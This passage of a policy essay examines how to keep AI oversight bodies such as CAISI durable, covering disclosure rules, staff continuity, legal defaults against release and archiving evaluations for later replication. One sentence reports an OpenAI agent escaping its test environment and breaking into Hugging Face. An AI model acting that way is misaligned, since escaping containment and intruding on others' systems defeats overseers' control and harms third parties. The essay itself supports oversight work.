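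Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI oversight than in waste disposal. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreeing on three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They warn that officials classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. Even when a finding is secret, the public file could record that it exists, when the office made it and who holds it.

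The Swedish file has no official editor. An AI file would go out of date within months, so it would need an editor and a regular review, perhaps every quarter. There is little evidence that such files help, but an office could write one in a few weeks, so even a small benefit would justify the effort.

### Overlapping staff and exercises

The Fogbank case shows how hard it can be to recover a skill after the people who had it leave, and Posiva found faults during its rehearsal before any spent fuel arrived. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the other features, but none of it comes from an office that tests AI.

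Overlapping appointments work only if the experienced person stays long enough to teach a successor, and in an AI office that person may have a much better offer elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues want to turn evaluation into a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules to discourage people from treating the work as a route to a job at an AI developer. They would also let companies lend staff to build shared testing tools. But borrowed staff, like the EU office's contractors, would take much of their know-how with them when they left.

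The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department. Outside organisations run centres of this kind, such as Los Alamos, and can usually pay more than the civil service. The centre still couldn't match the best offers from AI companies, but it might keep people for whom the present pay gap is only slightly too large.

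Exercises cost less than paying two people for one post. AI's rapid development also makes them more useful, because staff may have to deal with an unfamiliar kind of model before they have finished testing the last one. An office could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether a team that hadn't been told about it could find it. It could also rehearse a week in which a major developer withdrew access.

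### People who would miss the overseer

Eurajoki's council had good reason to stand by the Finnish repository because nuclear facilities provided a third of its tax revenue. American airlines had built their businesses on deregulation, so they had good reason to defend it. AI oversight has plenty of supporters, but few of them would suffer a comparable loss if it ended.

In November 2026, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The founders pointed to a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed that the law permanently authorise an independent AI agency.

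Some AI companies also want an overseer. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for "durable institutions capable of adapting as technology advances", and the company has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI's backing is useful, but it might end if an overseer blocked one of the company's models.

Political interest tends to rise after a scare. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that there might be sudden enthusiasm for strengthening CAISI if "some scary thing happens". People who use the overseer's work every week would be more dependable supporters. ABC News compares AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. Car buyers would notice if those results stopped appearing. A testing office that can't publish its results therefore loses readers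 who might later support it.

The historical cases all indicate that supporters help, but the cases come from very different fields, and none shows how many supporters an AI office would need or how much they would need to have at stake.

### If the overseer stops working

The salt around buried waste stays in place even without guards. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a legal default that forbids companies from releasing an advanced model until the overseer approves it. If the overseer lost its staff, companies could not legally release new advanced models until someone restored the overseer.

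Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a rule. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, private auditors might later share the work of examining developers. The government would always act as a backstop, and only it could impose binding consequences.

This kind of default can also change what companies want. By the early 1990s, American drug companies were losing money while they waited for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and in 1992 they accepted fees that paid for more reviewers. An AI developer waiting for a model to be reviewed would have a similar reason to want a well-staffed overseer. It would also have a reason to lobby against the rule or press for easy approvals, and critics think the fees have made the FDA too eager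 to approve drugs.

Unlike a salt bed, a legal default has gaps. It may not reach foreign developers, and a rule that covers only public release would let a company use a dangerous model internally. The SAFE AI Act is meant to prevent this by requiring tests before internal use as well. A hostile government could even withhold resources from the overseer to delay a company it disliked.

Experience with buried waste provides almost no evidence on whether such a default would work. Experience with medicines is more relevant, but a regulator can take a drug off the market much more completely than it can withdraw a published model.

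### Testing the features on CAISI

In 2026 CAISI lost two directors, received an order to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, and had an appropriation of only $10 million. If all seven features had existed at the start of the year, they would probably have had these effects:

| Feature | Loss of two directors | Halt to publication | $10 million appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties with dates | No effect | Could have prevented it, if a statute required publication | No effect |
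| Reserved money | No effect | No effect | Could have prevented the shortage, if the reserve matched the work |
| Independent custodians | Some relief, as Britain could continue testing | Some relief, if Britain published its own findings | Some relief from sharing costs |
| Short public file | Some help for each new director | Would have made missing reports easier to notice | No effect |
| Overlap and exercises | Would have softened the loss | No effect | No effect, and they cost money |
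| Supporters with a stake | Might have made a dismissal more costly | Might have shortened it | Might have won a larger budget |
| Default against release | No effect on the vacancy, but untested models would have had to wait | No effect | Would have given companies a reason to want more reviewers |

A statute could have required CAISI to publish each assessment within 60 days or give Congress its reasons for withholding it. An order to staff could not lawfully have overridden that requirement. The House bill leaves publication to the director, so it would not have prevented the halt. CAISI published more assessments after Senator Budd complained about the order, but there is no evidence that his complaint was the cause.

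None of the seven features would have kept Collin Burns as director once the White House wanted someone else. The centre's technical staff limited the damage by completing the GLM-5.2 assessment and the joint study of Kimi K3 in the same summer that Chris Fall resigned. The change of director may have done more harm during the government's argument over Mythos, when a newcomer had to deal with people the president already listened to.

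Reserved money would have helped only if there had been enough of it, and a guaranteed $10 million would have been too little. CAISI's loan came from outside its yearly appropriation but only postponed the problem.

Some reformers would move the office. In July 2026, Lawfare compared possible homes for an AI regulator. It judged that a new independent agency would offer the cleanest start but be the hardest to get through Congress, and that the Commerce Department leans towards industry. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the head of a new agency too, if it enforced rules. The White House couldn't directly dismiss the director of a federally funded research centre, who would work for a contractor, but the department could still shrink or end the contract.

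CAISI has a more basic weakness. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. A default against release would change that, but the other six features would not.

### Repeating an evaluation in 2036

Suppose that in 2036 somebody wants to repeat CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, and everyone who ran the original tests has left. Investigators might have found an old copy of the model in a hospital's software after an accident, or a new director might want to know whether ten years of test scores are comparable.

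The successors would first need the tests. CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking challenges, is public, although somebody would have to keep the software working. PortBench is private, so CAISI's copy may be the only one. The successors would also need to know how CAISI ran the tests. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. AI models graded some of the answers, so the archive should include the grading model and its instructions. CAISI also wrote its own version of ExploitBench, a public test of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and the original might give a different score.

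GLM-5.2 itself would be fairly easy to keep, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled. But the successors would need the version CAISI used, a compressed form of the weights known as FP8. CAISI chose it because Z.ai seemed to use the same form for its own customers.

The American models in the comparison would be much harder to test again. CAISI reached them through online services, and for the capability tests it used non-public versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards turned off. Repeating the tests in 2036 would require the companies to still exist, still have the weights, and agree to recreate those versions.

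In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to let a government office run the models. An access agreement could require this for ten or fifteen years. Giving the office its own copy would preserve access if the company collapsed, but it would also create another place from which the weights could be stolen.

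The computing environment will probably age faster than the weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200, B200 and B300 chips. Few of these chips may still work in 2036, and newer ones can produce slightly different output. The archive should therefore contain the testing software and every setting, including the maximum answer length and the amount of randomness in the model's choices.

It should also include a known result to check against. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that its own set-up worked. Its successors could start the same way. If GLM-5.2 again scored about 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they would have some reason to trust the new set-up.

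Even a faithful repeat would not give exactly the same score. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking challenges. If *p* is that share and *n* is the number of challenges, the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.393 × 0.607/285) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

The difference between two independent results has a standard error √2 times that of a single result, or about 4.1 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 8 points. The successors would use the same challenges as CAISI, so their result should usually be closer to CAISI's than that. A gap of 10 points would suggest a missing setting or the wrong version of the model.

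A record of the reasons would help them find the cause. In its assessment, CAISI explains why it chose the compressed weights. It also warns that its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and limits on how much text a model can use. It marks one score for a DeepSeek model as an estimate based on part of a test. Without that note, someone might spend weeks trying to reproduce the score by running the full test.

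A reader still couldn't tell from the cover when CAISI finished the assessment, which is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. Testers have only recently begun to agree on how to keep such records. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance by March 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

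Few old evaluations would be worth this effort. All five models in CAISI's main comparison scored at least 97% on one set of 30 mathematics problems, so hardly anyone will need to repeat that test. An office could keep full archives only for evaluations that influenced a decision, such as delaying a release, or that might matter in a later accident inquiry.

The office could also test an archive long before 2036. A year after an evaluation, it could ask staff who had not worked on the evaluation to repeat it using only the archive. If they got stuck, they could probably still phone the people who ran the original.
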